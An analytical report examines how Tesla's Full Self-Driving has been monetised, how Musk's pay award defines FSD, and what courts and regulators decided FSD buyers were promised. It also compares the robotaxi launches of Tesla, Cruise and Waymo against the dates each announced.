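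The 2022 release let the car steer itself through a town, which came closest to what customers had bought, at least for those who bought from the 2019 list. It was still a Level 2 system. The 2024 release mostly extended existing software to another model and improved what the car could do in a car park. After all three releases, the owner remained responsible for watching the car.

The $326m equalled nearly 5% of Tesla's $7.08bn operating income for 2024. A release of similar size would matter more now. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports operating income of only $398m for that quarter, down 57% on the year before, so another $326m would have raised it by about four fifths.

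A manager with a weak quarter and a nearly finished feature therefore has a reason to ship it before the quarter ends. Tesla's filings don't show that anyone did this. They record what the company released and how much revenue followed, but not why it chose the date. Each time, the company also had an obvious innocent motive, since customers had already paid and were waiting. Three releases in five years are too few to reveal a pattern. Evidence that revenue influenced the timing would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages in which managers discussed the revenue before setting a date.

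This reward for releasing features will shrink as Tesla works through its older contracts. Tesla ended outright sales of FSD in February 2026, so new customers pay a monthly fee, most of which becomes revenue soon after they pay it. New sales therefore don't build up prepayments that Tesla can count as revenue when it later releases a feature. The number of subscribers has become more important, and it now affects Musk's pay.

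### How the pay award defines FSD

The 2025 award offers Musk 423.7 million Tesla shares in twelve equal blocks. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, put the maximum at 12% of Tesla's voting shares. To earn each block, Musk needs Tesla's market value to pass a set level, which rises from $2 trillion for the first block to $8.5 trillion for the last. Tesla must also have met any one of twelve operational milestones for the first block, any two for the second, and so on. Eight of the milestones are profit targets. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in commercial operation.

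The proxy statement that shareholders voted on defines FSD as an advanced driving system, "regardless of the marketing name used", that can perform transportation tasks with "autonomous or similar functionality" under specified driving conditions.

The clause about names is sensible, because neither Musk nor the shareholders should gain or lose when Tesla renames the product again. The words "or similar" are more important. They allow a system that is not autonomous to qualify if it does something comparable, and the definition does not specify how comparable it must be. It also sets no minimum for "specified driving conditions", so a system that works only on motorways, with the driver watching throughout, could arguably qualify.

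The *Q2 2026 Update* reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, using a measure that, according to a footnote, follows the pay award. Another footnote states that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla is therefore already counting supervised software towards the award's milestone of 10 million subscriptions, and could reach it without any customer's car ever driving unsupervised.

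The measure of "subscriptions" also includes people who paid for FSD upfront, though it leaves out free trials. The first figure Tesla published was 1.1 million for the end of 2025, of which about 70%, or some 770,000, were outright purchases, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses 'FSD subscriber' count for the first time*. An owner who prepaid in 2019, and whose Hardware 3 computer will never support unsupervised driving, counts towards Musk's milestone for as long as the car is active.

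Tesla's count of FSD "subscriptions", which includes people who bought the software upfront, had risen to 1.74 million by the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier (Lambert, *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*, 2026). Tesla still does not say how many of them pay monthly. It stopped selling FSD outright in February, so most of the 640,000 added since December are probably monthly subscribers, and upfront buyers probably now make up around half of the total.

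Demand for the supervised product is growing. In North America, FSD came with more than 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in the third quarter of 2026, up from 55% in the second. Lambert pointed out that Tesla had not defined this percentage, so it is hard to know how many of these customers will keep paying the US price of $99 a month.

Tesla added about 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter. If it kept up that pace, it would reach the award's target of 10 million in the second half of 2034, about a year before the September 2035 deadline. At the second quarter's pace of 200,000, it would miss the deadline by more than a year. The target is demanding, but Tesla could plausibly reach it by selling more subscriptions to its current product.

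The robotaxi milestone would be harder to reach with supervised software. The annual report summarises it as "1 million Robotaxis in commercial operation", which leaves open, among other things, how much each car must be used. But when Tesla counts robotaxis towards the 20-million-vehicle milestone, it includes only "unsupervised Robotaxis". The *Q2 2026 Update* shows that its San Francisco Bay Area service uses a safety driver, while those in Texas and Florida were expanding without one. If the directors apply the same restriction to the robotaxi milestone, cars with a safety driver will not count towards the million.

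### Who certifies the result, and what else has to happen

Tesla's "disinterested" directors, those with no personal stake in the award, certify each milestone. This excludes Musk and probably his brother Kimbal, since both withdrew from an earlier decision on Musk's pay. The directors mostly have to count FSD subscriptions, using rules that are already public, but they may have more to interpret for robotaxis.

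Tesla's directors are not an outside judge, because they represent one side of the bargain. Musk is the seller, and the shareholders they represent are the buyers, who give up part of their ownership in exchange. Critics doubt that the directors represent shareholders vigorously enough, and some facts support them. Tesla said in an April 2026 amendment to its annual report that its outside directors have received most of their pay in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises. In 2025, certain directors also returned $277m to the company to settle a shareholder's lawsuit over the board's pay, without admitting wrongdoing. Options are a common form of pay and align directors with shareholders in one respect, but a director who holds them also benefits if investors welcome the news that Tesla has reached a milestone.

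The market-value condition limits how much Musk could gain from a generous definition of FSD. Ten million subscriptions earn him nothing if Tesla is worth less than $2 trillion. Meridian Compensation Partners estimates that it was worth about $1 trillion around the time of the vote. A brief jump in the share price would not be enough, because Tesla uses averages over both 30 days and six months. But a persuasive announcement about FSD could both bring in subscribers and raise the share price, because much of the case for valuing Tesla at several trillion dollars rests on autonomy.

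Musk must also remain chief executive, or run product development or operations, until the shares he earns vest, meaning that they become fully his. Shares earned in the first five years vest seven and a half years after the grant, and later ones after ten years. He can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, which matters because he had asked for more voting influence. He must keep them for at least five years after earning them, with some exceptions. The last two blocks also require a plan for his succession. Tesla can reclaim shares if it has to correct its accounts.

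Some terms loosen the requirements for Musk's pay. Tesla refers to the "deemed achievement" of certain product goals, which can involve measuring the company's market value over a full year. If another company took over Tesla, Musk could earn shares based on market value alone, without meeting any operational milestone.

A rough calculation shows how much the FSD milestone could be worth to Musk. Suppose Tesla has delivered 20 million vehicles, has met no other milestone and reaches a market value of $2.5 trillion. Musk has then earned one block of shares. If FSD subscriptions pass 10 million, he earns a second. With the 3.75 billion shares that existed at the end of 2025, each share would be worth about $667. Musk receives only the value above $334.09, so the second block of 35.3 million shares would be worth nearly $12bn if the price held until they vested.

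After vehicle deliveries, FSD subscriptions may be the easiest milestone to reach. The lowest profit target is $50bn of adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) in a year, and Tesla made about $15bn in the four quarters to June 2026. It had also not yet started making its humanoid robots for sale.

The target for vehicle deliveries is even easier to meet. Tesla had delivered 8 million cars by the middle of 2025 and counts all of them toward the target, so it needed 12 million more in ten years, or 1.2 million a year. It delivered about 1.75 million in the four quarters to June 2026.

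Tesla was more cautious about FSD in its accounts. At the end of 2025 it judged that only the vehicle milestone was probable within the term of the award. A company must start recording the expense of an award once it considers a milestone probable, and for the vehicle milestone that expense comes to about $10bn over roughly a decade. If Tesla also judged 10 million FSD subscriptions probable, it would have to record a further expense of broadly similar size, which would lower its reported profits.

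### The board's reasons and the objections

The board mainly argued that Tesla needed to keep Musk and had nothing in place to motivate him. He had met every target in his 2018 award, but Delaware's Court of Chancery struck it down in January 2024, and the state's Supreme Court did not reinstate it until December 2025. Robyn Denholm, the board's chair, wrote to shareholders in October that the directors had considered a future without Musk and "did not believe it was the future that our shareholders deserve" (Energy-Storage.news, *Tesla reports record energy storage deployments and profit ahead of vote*). The board could also say that it was asking for a great deal in return, since the top profit target of $400bn a year is about thirty times the $13bn that Meridian Compensation Partners gave as the starting point.

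Under Tesla's definition, Musk started with nearly a tenth of the 10 million FSD subscriptions that the milestone requires. The company later reported 0.95 million active subscriptions for June 2025, before the board made the award. Most of these were presumably upfront purchases. The consultancy, which called the goals extraordinary, was therefore not quite right to describe the milestone as signing up 10 million subscribers "from scratch".

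ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, opposed the award, saying it was excessive, would dilute other shareholders and would not serve long-term investors. In an open letter that October, SHARE (2025), a Canadian organisation for responsible investment, criticised the board for failing to supervise management. It argued that the determination to keep Musk had damaged Tesla's reputation and delayed goals such as full self-driving. The board expected the award to speed up that work, and shareholders approved it.

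These objections mostly concern the size of the award and the independence of the directors. The definition of FSD raises a narrower problem, because it rewards Musk for how many people have the product rather than for what it can do. This is defensible, since directors can count subscriptions far more reliably than they can judge autonomy, and customers' willingness to pay $99 a month is good evidence that the software is useful. Shareholders may also care more about subscription income than about the software's SAE level.

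The board wrote this definition of FSD in advance, and the shareholders who would bear the cost could read it and vote against it, so it is not an example of definitional drift. It doesn't change what Tesla owes its earlier customers, who never agreed to such a definition.

The defence is weaker for the upfront buyers. Many of them paid years ago for something Tesla has not delivered, so their payments are little evidence of how useful the software is today. The board could have excluded them, or required 10 million unsupervised subscriptions. Tesla separates supervised from unsupervised driving when it decides which robotaxis to add to its vehicle count, so it is hard to argue that the distinction was too difficult to draw.

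## What courts and regulators decided FSD buyers had been promised

FSD buyers have sued Tesla in several countries, and California's motor vehicle regulator brought and won its own case over the product's name. Tesla won the two main court decisions of 2026, both in October, though neither court found that it had delivered a car that drives itself. The courts and the regulator each looked for the promise in a different place: a sentence on a website, the functions in a package, or the name on the order page.

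### The American class action

Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD on a new Model S, and sued in September 2022. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed all the warranty claims. She let LoSavio continue with claims of fraud, negligence and false advertising, but only where they rested on Tesla's claim that its cars already had the hardware for full self-driving or on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States.

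LoSavio also wanted to sue on behalf of other Californian buyers. In an American class action, the court must first certify the class. For money claims, it must find that the questions class members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. California's consumer laws make this easier because the test is whether a statement would have misled a reasonable person, so buyers do not each have to prove what they believed. But they must still have come across the statement, which courts readily assume when a company prints it on the packaging.

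In August 2025 Lin decided that the hardware claim came close to that. Tesla uses no independent dealers or conventional advertising, so the Autopilot page of its website was typically the only detailed written description of FSD. She inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package had read it. Tesla countered that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that many of the 11 million had not come to buy FSD, so the figures were weak evidence of what FSD buyers had read.

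The cross-country prediction failed the same test. Musk had made it four times, but there was no evidence that it had ever appeared on Tesla's website. One of his posts drew about 2,300 engagements and another about 300, and his 200 million followers did not prove that buyers had seen either post.

Lin certified two classes of Californians who had paid for FSD between October 2016 and July 2024 and had not agreed to arbitration, plus a third class that sought an injunction. LoSavio's lawyers asked for full refunds. Under California law, a buyer recovers the difference between the price and the value of what they received. The lawyers put that value at zero, arguing that Tesla had delivered nothing it could plausibly market as safe, reliable self-driving. Lin left the dispute over value for later.

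The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear Tesla's appeal, and Lin paused the case on 5 January 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). On 16 October, three appeal judges threw out all three classes, which had lasted fourteen months. Buyers could order FSD without opening the Autopilot page, so the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had seen the hardware claim (Ehsan, *Tesla Just Won in Court*, 2026). The judges did not rule on whether the claim was true, and the case remains open (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

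The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument in support of Tesla in its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It argued that someone could walk into a Tesla sales centre and order FSD for what it already did. It also said a court should presume that everyone saw a statement only if the statement was impossible to avoid.

Suppose 100 people buy FSD. Fifty read the Autopilot page, 20 hear Musk promise a date in an interview, 20 rely on a salesperson and ten on a friend. All of them may have expected the same driverless car, and many may have good individual claims. But no single statement reached more than half of them, so a trial about any one statement would include people it never influenced, and the court would have to question each buyer to find out whom it had influenced. A company that spreads a promise over pages, posts and interviews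 is therefore harder to sue collectively than one that prints it on the box, even if the scattered version reaches more people.

Lin's inference was probably right about most buyers, since few people spend $8,000 on software without looking it up. The appeal judges wanted something closer to certainty, which is reasonable if buyers who saw nothing would otherwise share in the damages. Everyone who paid for FSD saw the name "Full Self-Driving", but the claims that survived in 2024 rested on the hardware statement and the cross-country prediction, not on the name.

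### What individual buyers can still do

LoSavio can continue with his own claim. Ehsan notes that other buyers can sue alone or propose a narrower class of people who can show they saw the statement. The appeal judges' ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind courts in other cases.

David Waller's lawsuit, the Kentucky case from June 2026, may test how much room remains. He wants to represent buyers nationwide whose cars have Hardware 3 or earlier. Migliaccio & Rathod say that before he bought, he had read Tesla's order page and fourteen news articles, thirteen of them from Electrek. This list strengthens his own claim by showing what persuaded him, but it may make a class harder to certify because few other buyers will have read the same articles.

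Many buyers can't go to court because, since May 2017, Tesla's purchase agreements have sent disputes to a private arbitrator unless the buyer opts out. Waller had 30 days to opt out by letter and sent the letter a week after ordering.

Buyers can win in arbitration. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered Tesla to refund the $10,000 that Marc Dobin, a lawyer, had paid for FSD. But an award settles only one dispute, and Lin thought that buyers had little reason to sue individually because the sums were small and suing was expensive. The invented carmaker owed 100,000 buyers $8,000 each, or $800m in total. If one buyer in a hundred went to arbitration and all of those buyers won, the company would repay only $8m.

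### The Seoul ruling and the partial-delivery argument

The South Korean case was about delivery more than advertising. Eighty-eight owners who had bought cars with FSD between 2019 and 2022 sued in December 2024, according to Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*. They argued that Tesla had broken its contract by failing to provide the promised functions within a reasonable time, and asked for up to 9 million won each, about $6,700. The Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim on 29 October 2026. Its reasoning appears in Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026) and, with the judge's words in Chinese translation, in 凤凰网's *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026):

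1. The FSD option did not promise driving without human intervention, so the owners were wrong to read it as Level 5.
2. Tesla owed them the self-driving functions that were technically possible and that the law allowed.
3. Buyers knew that some functions could take a long time and had no fixed date, so lateness was not a breach, and Tesla was not responsible for delays that regulation caused.
4. Tesla had already delivered part of the package: basic Autopilot, Enhanced Autopilot and, through a recent update for Hardware 3 cars, traffic-light recognition and city driving.

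Delivering some functions helps Tesla only if it sold a list of functions, in which case a buyer who has parking, motorway driving and city driving has most of the package. If Tesla sold a single capability, a car that needs no driver, that buyer has not received it. Software that handles 95% of the driving doesn't let an owner read on the way to work, because he still has to watch the road the whole time.

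The product's name fits the list poorly. "Self-driving" alone could mean a system that does part of the driving, but "full" seems to rule that out, and Tesla first sold the package alongside a cheaper one, Enhanced Autopilot, that already did part of the driving. Still, "full" does not have to mean Level 5. A car that drove itself around Seoul but stopped in heavy snow would be Level 4, and most buyers would probably have accepted it. The owners chose the most demanding reading, which was easier to reject. But the court's decision also ruled out Level 4, because it found that Tesla had never promised driving without human intervention.

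The court's best argument is that a name is only a label, and that a buyer who reads a list of features should not expect more than those features. If Tesla's Korean order page resembled the American one, this argument is fairly strong against these owners, who all bought in 2019 or later.

Even so, partial delivery is a better defence against a full refund than against a partial one. If a customer pays 9 million won for six functions and receives four, the seller has a good claim to keep the price of those four but a much weaker claim to the rest. California's measure, price minus value received, would give the customer a partial refund. The Korean judges did not make that calculation because they found no breach.

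It's also unclear when Tesla could be in breach on this reading, because a duty to provide whatever is feasible and lawful, with no deadline, can easily outlast the car. Some of the owners waited about seven years for city driving, which apparently arrived while they were suing. Their lawyer, Hwang Yoon Koo, disputes that they have it in working form, and told reporters that the package cannot work properly on their cars unless Tesla replaces the cameras and other hardware. According to Colliander, the court held that owners were not entitled to the version that newer Hardware 4 cars run. Musk's admission that Hardware 3 will never drive unsupervised did not help them, since on the court's reading nobody had promised unsupervised driving.

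Hwang also objected that the court made customers bear the consequences of the seller's failure to get regulatory approval. The facts in South Korea give this some force. A Tesla executive told parliament in October that about 45,000 of the 230,000 Teslas on the country's roads could run FSD. Those cars were built in the United States, and a trade agreement allows them to use it. Cars built in China need separate permission. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*, also puts the share that can legally use FSD at 20%. Whether an owner can legally use FSD therefore depends partly on where Tesla chose to build the car.

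Judge Lin had been more suspicious of the regulatory explanation for the delay. LoSavio's side presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California. She thought a trial could examine whether Tesla's repeated references to regulatory approval had led buyers to blame regulators for a delay that was really technical.

### California's case against the names

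The California DMV accused Tesla of breaking state rules against misleading advertising by car makers and dealers, so it did not have to establish what any particular buyer had read or paid for. It cited the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and Tesla's description of trips that need no action from the person in the driver's seat. In late 2025 an administrative law judge agreed that this marketing was deceptive, because the cars needed constant supervision, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the finding but held back the suspension to give Tesla time to change its marketing.

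Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. In February 2026 the DMV dropped its threat of suspension, announcing that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding. It had complained that no customer came forward in the case to report a problem. That would be a good objection to paying damages, but the DMV's decision was about Tesla's marketing and gave no buyer a refund.

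A newer California law, in effect since January 2023, bars carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial driving automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They also may not imply that the feature has functions it does not include, so a company can no longer name a Level 2 feature after a capability it hopes to add later. The law came too late to prevent most of the sales at issue in these lawsuits, because Tesla had already been selling FSD for six years when it took effect.

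### The Australian and Chinese cases

Australian buyers have taken the hardware claim to the Federal Court in a class action, *Hansen v. Tesla Motors Australia*. The case began in February 2025 and covers people who bought or leased a Model 3 or Model Y between May 2021 and February 2025. They allege that the hardware cannot support autonomous or nearly autonomous driving, that the cars brake suddenly when they don't need to, and that the battery range was exaggerated. Levine (2025) reports in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* that Tesla denies mischaracterising its products. Tesla now states in its Australian description of FSD that the driver must stay attentive, but the buyers are challenging what it told them earlier.

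As of August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence and had not settled. Unlike American courts, the Federal Court of Australia does not have to certify a class before the case can proceed. Seven people with related claims and one substantial common issue are enough to begin. The Australian buyers may therefore get further than LoSavio's class did, though when the court considers damages, they could still face questions about who saw which statement.

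In China, ten owners have sued jointly for refunds and for damages of three times the price of FSD or of the whole car.

### What counted as the promise

| Forum | What it treated as the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial court, California, 2025 | Advertising: the hardware claim on Tesla's website | Buyers could sue together |
| Ninth Circuit, October 2026 | The same claim, if every buyer had seen it | Buyers could not sue together; no ruling on whether the claim was true |
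| Seoul court, October 2026 | The functions in the package, as technology and law allowed | No breach and no refund |
| California DMV, December 2025 | The names, and the marketing around them | Tesla changed the names; no refunds |

The name "Full Self-Driving" mattered most in the DMV proceeding. In the two court cases, judges focused on the hardware claim or the package's contents, and the word "Full" did little to help the buyers.

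Musk's statements have helped buyers less than their prominence would suggest. Lin declined to certify a class based on Musk's cross-country prediction. In a separate lawsuit by two pension and benefit funds that had invested in Tesla, the Ninth Circuit read his safety claims alongside the company's warning that the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges took him to mean only that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it. That case is only partly comparable to the FSD cases, because the investors challenged claims about how safe the technology was, while FSD buyers challenge promises about what it would become.

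Nearly all the dates came from Musk, and a buyer who relies on one of them must prove that he or she heard him give it. The order page and the contract make a promise without a deadline, which the Seoul court was willing to leave open.

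## Robotaxi services launched to announced dates

Outsiders can check a robotaxi launch more easily than a software update, because they can see on the announced day whether paying passengers can ride in a car without a driver. A company that isn't ready can postpone, send out cars that are not yet safe enough, or start on time with an employee still in the car. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have each run paid services in American cities, and each company or its parent made ambitious public forecasts. Only Tesla had also sold the capability to car owners in advance.

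### Tesla's Austin launch and the person in the car

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would open a paid service in Austin, Texas, that June, using cars with nobody in them. It opened on 22 June, but Tesla met that date by dropping the hardest part of the promise, the empty cars. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat.

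The observer was a sensible precaution and was visible to passengers. But Tesla still had to pay an employee to ride in the car, and nobody can be sure that the software would have worked without one. In September 2025 Tesla moved the observer to the driver's seat for trips that used a motorway.

In October 2025, Musk expected Tesla's robotaxis to operate without safety drivers in most of Austin by the end of the year, according to Longport (2025). He announced in January 2026 that Tesla had removed the monitors, but some cars still had them. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reports that Ethan McKanna, whose website Robotaxi Tracker follows the cars, saw no signs of the whole Austin service running without monitors until August, nearly fourteen months after its launch.

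Tesla's promises about coverage went the same way.

| What Tesla promised | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin, with monitors in the cars, and the San Francisco Bay Area, with drivers |
| January 2026: seven more metropolitan areas | End of June 2026 | Dallas and Houston by the deadline; Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July; Phoenix and Las Vegas still to come in December |
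| April 2026: a dozen states | End of 2026 | By early December, Texas and Florida, plus California with a driver |

Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) quotes the July 2025 forecast, which Musk qualified with "probably". The forecast was still far too high, since half the US population is about 170 million people and the whole Austin metropolitan area has roughly 2.5 million.

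Even the later launches were smaller than a list of cities implies. The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters story, found that the service in Houston and the Florida cities covered mostly quieter districts away from the centre. When Reuters tried it in Dallas and Houston, waits were long and sometimes no car was available. Tesla announced Tampa and Orlando on 21 July, the day before its earnings call, after several analysts had written about the slow expansion. The call very likely influenced the timing. But Tesla must have been preparing both cities for some time, so the call may have affected the date of the announcement without making the cars any less ready.

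Before the Austin launch, Musk had called Tesla's technology a general solution that would work anywhere, unlike Waymo's city-by-city approach. On the July 2026 call, his executives said they were also going city by city, because regulations differed and they wanted to solve operational problems with a small fleet first. This is a good way to run a new transport service, but Tesla had described a different approach to investors.

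### Four measures that are easy to stretch

"Driverless" can mean that nobody is in the driver's seat, that no employee is in the car, or that no human is supervising it, even remotely. Tesla's 2025 service in Austin was driverless only in the first sense.

The meaning of "unsupervised" has shifted in a similar way, and not always because of Tesla. On the October 2025 earnings call, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that cars without a driver had covered over 250,000 miles in Austin. The summary in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) calls these miles "unsupervised", though monitors were still riding in the cars. Nine months later, Tesla reported only 380,000 miles without a monitor, out of 2.5 million miles travelled by paying passengers.

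Tesla then reported one million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). By its shareholder meeting on 3 December, the figure was over ten million "autonomous" miles (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). The tenfold jump may simply reflect faster growth, though it looks suspicious alongside the change from "unsupervised" to "autonomous". The total had already been growing by about 17% a week between July and September, and another 13 weeks at that rate would bring it to nearly eight million. Tesla had also added Cybercabs to the Austin service on 3 September.

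Musk said in December that Tesla employees move stuck cars remotely. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports and questions whether the cars are at SAE Level 4. Under the SAE rule on remote staff, their level depends on whether the operators only moved cars that had already stopped safely or had to take over the driving.

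For the same reason, "miles without intervention" means little until the company says whose interventions it counts. Suppose that over 100,000 miles, monitors stop a fleet's cars ten times and remote staff move them 40 times. The company could accurately report 10,000 miles per intervention if it counted only the monitors, or 2,000 if it counted both. It could improve either figure by choosing easier roads.

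The number of cities served is the loosest measure. In July 2026 Tesla said its service was live in "seven major metros", including the Bay Area, where it used safety drivers. Electrek reported that Tesla's finance chief had earlier blamed regulations for the drivers there, an explanation much like the one Judge Lin had doubted in the LoSavio case. Waymo's total is also uncertain. After it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave the total as 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The area counted as one city also varies. According to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), it is more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco and 130 in Dallas.

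### Tesla's crash record

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The crash reports are a useful check on such claims because Tesla decides which incidents are notable.

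In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (November 2026) reported eight Cybercab crashes in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

At the December meeting Musk said he knew of "zero injuries" in the robotaxi fleet. A September report to NHTSA makes this doubtful, unless unverified claims of minor injury are excluded. According to The Machine Record's summary of the report, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car with two passengers drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one of them later claimed to have sought medical care. Any injury was minor, and nobody appears to have verified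 it.

Motorhead analyzed the NHTSA data and found that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. This deserves attention, but a fleet that has just entered new cities may be driving on harder roads, and a few low-speed collisions can change the rate a lot. Ten million miles is also too few to assess the risk of deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average human fleet would probably have driven the same distance without one.

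### Cruise's expansion and suspension

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco company, in 2016. In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50bn a year by 2030. Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco that September and began charging for them in June 2022. In its annual report for 2022, GM set the goal of delivering the service "as soon as possible" but said that safety would determine the pace.

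In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, so the car pulled out of traffic as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and later cut about a quarter of its staff.

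The suspension was partly about what Cruise had told officials. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed the DMV and NHTSA. At those meetings, Cruise tried to play a video of the whole accident, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

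Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It did not blame commercial pressure or find that anyone had set out to deceive. It came closest to suggesting a commercial motive when it observed that bad press was mounting while Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco, and that executives became fixated on showing the Nissan had caused the accident.

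The lawyers examined how Cruise dealt with officials after the accident and left the safety of its cars and operations to engineers, so their findings do not show that the expansion was justified. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the collision and explained what the software did, but did not assess whether Cruise had put too many cars on the road too soon. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

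### Waymo's slower removal of the driver

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. In late 2017 it started testing cars near Phoenix with no one in the driver's seat, and said it would open a driverless service to the public in 2018. It launched a paid service that December, but with trained drivers behind the wheel, a compromise much like Tesla's in Austin.

Waymo then kept the service small, offering some rides without a driver to a limited group before it opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. That month it published its method for deciding when a car was ready, along with an account of every collision in 6.1 million miles of driving in the area, including those that simulations showed would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. Outsiders could check this material before Waymo opened to the public in San Francisco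 and Los Angeles.

Waymo missed its early forecasts by years. In 2018 it planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026 add up to roughly 3,600 cars in Waymo's ten largest markets. Investors bore the cost of the delay. People who believed the forecast had not paid Waymo for a car that was supposed to drive itself, and doubters lost nothing by waiting.

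Waymo's service is now far larger than Tesla's. It had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger, so miles driven don't measure service delivered for Waymo either. It was still growing in October, when it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

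Waymo's safety evidence is also much stronger. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a newer study that also found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest.

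### Whether the date was the cause

Tesla's record suggests that announced dates changed what it called a launch more than how much risk it took. It met the June 2025 date with an observer in the car, then let later dates pass while it kept the observers. Musk gave a plausible reason on the July 2026 call, according to AllMind's transcript. If a robotaxi injured even one person, he said, it would be worldwide news and regulators would "immediately clamp down". Cruise's suspension shows that he had grounds to worry. A company that fears both a missed date and an injury has good reason to launch a small service, keep a human nearby and describe the service generously.

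Waymo launched with drivers in 2018 although it had no customers waiting for software they had paid for, so selling the capability in advance does not seem to be necessary for such a launch. Tesla differs mainly in how much depends on the announcement. Its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings in July 2026, largely on the promise of robotaxis and robots, and Musk's pay award includes a robotaxi milestone.

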